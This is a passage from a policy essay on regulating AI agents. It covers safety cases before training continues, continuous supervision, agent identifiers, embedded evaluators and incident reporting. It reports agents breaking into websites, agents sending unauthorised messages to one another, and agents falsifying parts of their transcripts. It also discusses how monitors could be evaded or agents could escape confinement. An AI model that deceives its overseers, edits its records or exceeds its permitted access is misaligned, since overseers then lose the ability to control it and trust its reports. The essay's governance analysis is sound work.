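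The developers also had reasons to delay safeguards. Twenty-two said that safeguards added engineering costs, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described risks as partly someone else's responsibility, such as that of another team whose software their agent used. One developer called the disclaimer their team relied on "a crappy solution".

The developers interviewed all worked for one company and had experience dealing with the risks of agents, so developers elsewhere may well be less careful. Several of the researchers worked for IBM at the time, though colleagues from outside the company helped analyse the interviews.

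This is a serious problem for any law that lets firms identify their own risks. An agent that breaks into a stranger's website may still produce an excellent report for the customer, so a developer who thinks mainly about product quality could overlook the break-in.

However, eleven of the developers interviewed took legal consequences into account, so a law that names harm to outsiders could lead developers to give that harm higher priority. Studies of other industries give some reason for optimism. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear found that American factories cut their toxic releases by more in states that made them plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals than factories elsewhere did, although the advantage seems to have faded after about six years.

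A firm can also satisfy the regulator with good paperwork. Reed and colleagues complain that an official can confirm that a company tested its system and never judge whether the test was any good. They also cite a review by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, of the first risk assessments under the country's online safety law. Ofcom found that many companies had left out important information about governance or failed to make clear who was responsible for the assessment.

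### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case requires a company to argue for a conclusion, usually that a system is safe enough to deploy, which makes it harder for the company to rely on a list of completed tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and considers how to adapt it to the most advanced AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training continues, which would bring the check forward to training, where several of that year's incidents began.

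Suppose a developer wants to continue training an agent that can use software tools. Its safety case might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, that a monitor will alert someone within ten minutes if it does, and that this person can stop every copy of the agent. To support the first claim, the developer could show that an outside team tried for two weeks to reach the internet from the agent's environment and failed. A reviewer should then ask whether the agent, or 1,000 agents working together, might find a way out that a few people missed. If the developer had already seen agents sending one another unauthorised messages, as OpenAI had by May, it would have to explain why the safety case still held.

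A bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. An AI developer under pressure to release its next model has at least as much reason to assume from the start that the model is safe.

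An independent reviewer has to assess the safety case and be able to reject it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) argued on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities. Capability is a sensible basis for deciding which companies need to write a safety case, but a poor one for judging whether the case succeeds, because two models with similar capabilities can behave very differently when they meet a barrier.

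### Watching agents while they work

Regulators mostly review a company's actions afterwards, using information the company provides. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent checks of this kind don't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in what they do. Reed and colleagues want agents to be supervised while they are running. Supervisors would have live access to an agent's logs, test results and documentation, a clear procedure for raising the alarm, and possibly the power to suspend the agent.

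No regulator has enough staff to read the logs of millions of agents, so software would have to do most of the reading. Reed and colleagues report that a 2026 review for Britain's financial regulator recommended an AI-based supervisor of this sort. Such a supervisor could also detect patterns that no single company can. Suppose an update to a popular model makes banking agents approve some loans they should refuse. If each of 40 banks notices three odd approvals, none may investigate, but a supervisor that detects all 120 would have good reason to.

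Supervisors also need to know whose agent they are looking at. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), considered giving each agent an identifier and keeping records of its activity. With a register of identifiers, a website owner could find out who was responsible for an agent that had broken in. The researchers who linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents had to rely partly on the packages' names. An agent could hide by omitting its identifier, but websites could refuse agents without one, at least when they recognised them as agents.

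For the most advanced models, regulators could place evaluators inside the developer to examine unreleased models, training logs and internal reports, and to question staff. American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and they limit how long inspectors can stay at one plant to keep them independent. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have recognised in time what the agents' unauthorised messages meant. Three outside investigators later worked out much of what had happened, once they could read the transcripts.

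Another option is to reassess agents at certain points. Ning and Ding suggest doing so after a major software update, after perhaps 12 months of use, or when people report that a system's relationships with its users have changed significantly. This takes far fewer resources than constant supervision, but an agent can do a lot of damage in 12 months.

Incident reports are also fairly cheap if companies look for incidents, but Reed and colleagues point out that the law can discourage them from looking. A company that monitors its agents closely collects evidence that regulators in several fields can use against it, while one that barely monitors them can plausibly claim ignorance. Aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional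 violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A scheme for agents could similarly reduce the fine for a company that reports a break-in promptly, and still let the victim sue.

### Who supervises the supervisors?

Continuous supervision requires people who understand both the agent and the industry it works in. Reed and colleagues suspect that only staff at the largest AI companies may have this expertise, and suggest that regulation might make those companies do the analysis. This may be realistic, but the companies being supervised would then decide what the supervisor learns. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though Reed and colleagues take responsibility for the views in it.

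*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from financial regulation, lists other ways that supervision could go wrong. Companies lobby regulators and hire their former staff. High compliance costs can protect the biggest developers, since only they can afford them. The government may also change its mind about safety. In 2025, the United States revoked its main executive order on AI and later changed the remit of its AI safety institute. A government with live access to every agent's logs could also learn a great deal about the agents' users.

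These objections apply more to giving one agency unlimited access than to supervision itself. The law could allow live access only for agents that can cause serious harm, have an independent body hold the logs, and require a court order before anyone uses them for another purpose. Smaller companies could have simpler duties.

The objection that AI supervisors may also be unreliable is harder to answer. Seventeen of the developers at IBM worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because the safeguards ran on language models. One said that adding an AI checker introduced "another point of failure". In July, some of OpenAI's agents also falsified small parts of their transcripts, so a supervisor that relied on an agent's own account would sometimes get false information. It would need logs from the surrounding software, which the agent can't edit.

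### What each proposal needs

In the table below, a cooperative system is one that doesn't try to defeat the measure.

| Proposal | Does it need a stated purpose? | Must someone foresee specific harms? | Does it need a cooperative system? | Does it need an expert regulator? | What does it cost in usefulness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine the agent | Yes, to decide which tools it needs | To some extent; assessors must spot dangerous tools and combinations | No, if the limits hold outside the model | Moderately | Little for routine jobs, a lot for open-ended work |
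| Cap its agency | No, except to set limits for each sector | No | Partly; a model might learn to mislead the probes | Yes, and the measurements are still untested | Unknown, but probably a lot for long tasks |
| Make it obey the law | No | No, but lawmakers must have foreseen the type of conduct | Yes | Yes, to test whether obedience is genuine | Little for clear crimes, more if it stops whenever the law is unclear |
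| Regulate the company's risk management | Not always, though it helps | Yes, by the company | Not necessarily, but it needs a conscientious company | Yes, to judge the quality of the company's work | Depends on the safeguards the company chooses |
| Supervise continuously | No | Less than the others, but someone must recognise harm when it appears | Partly; agents may falsify records they can edit | Yes, more than any other proposal | Little directly, but it costs money and privacy |
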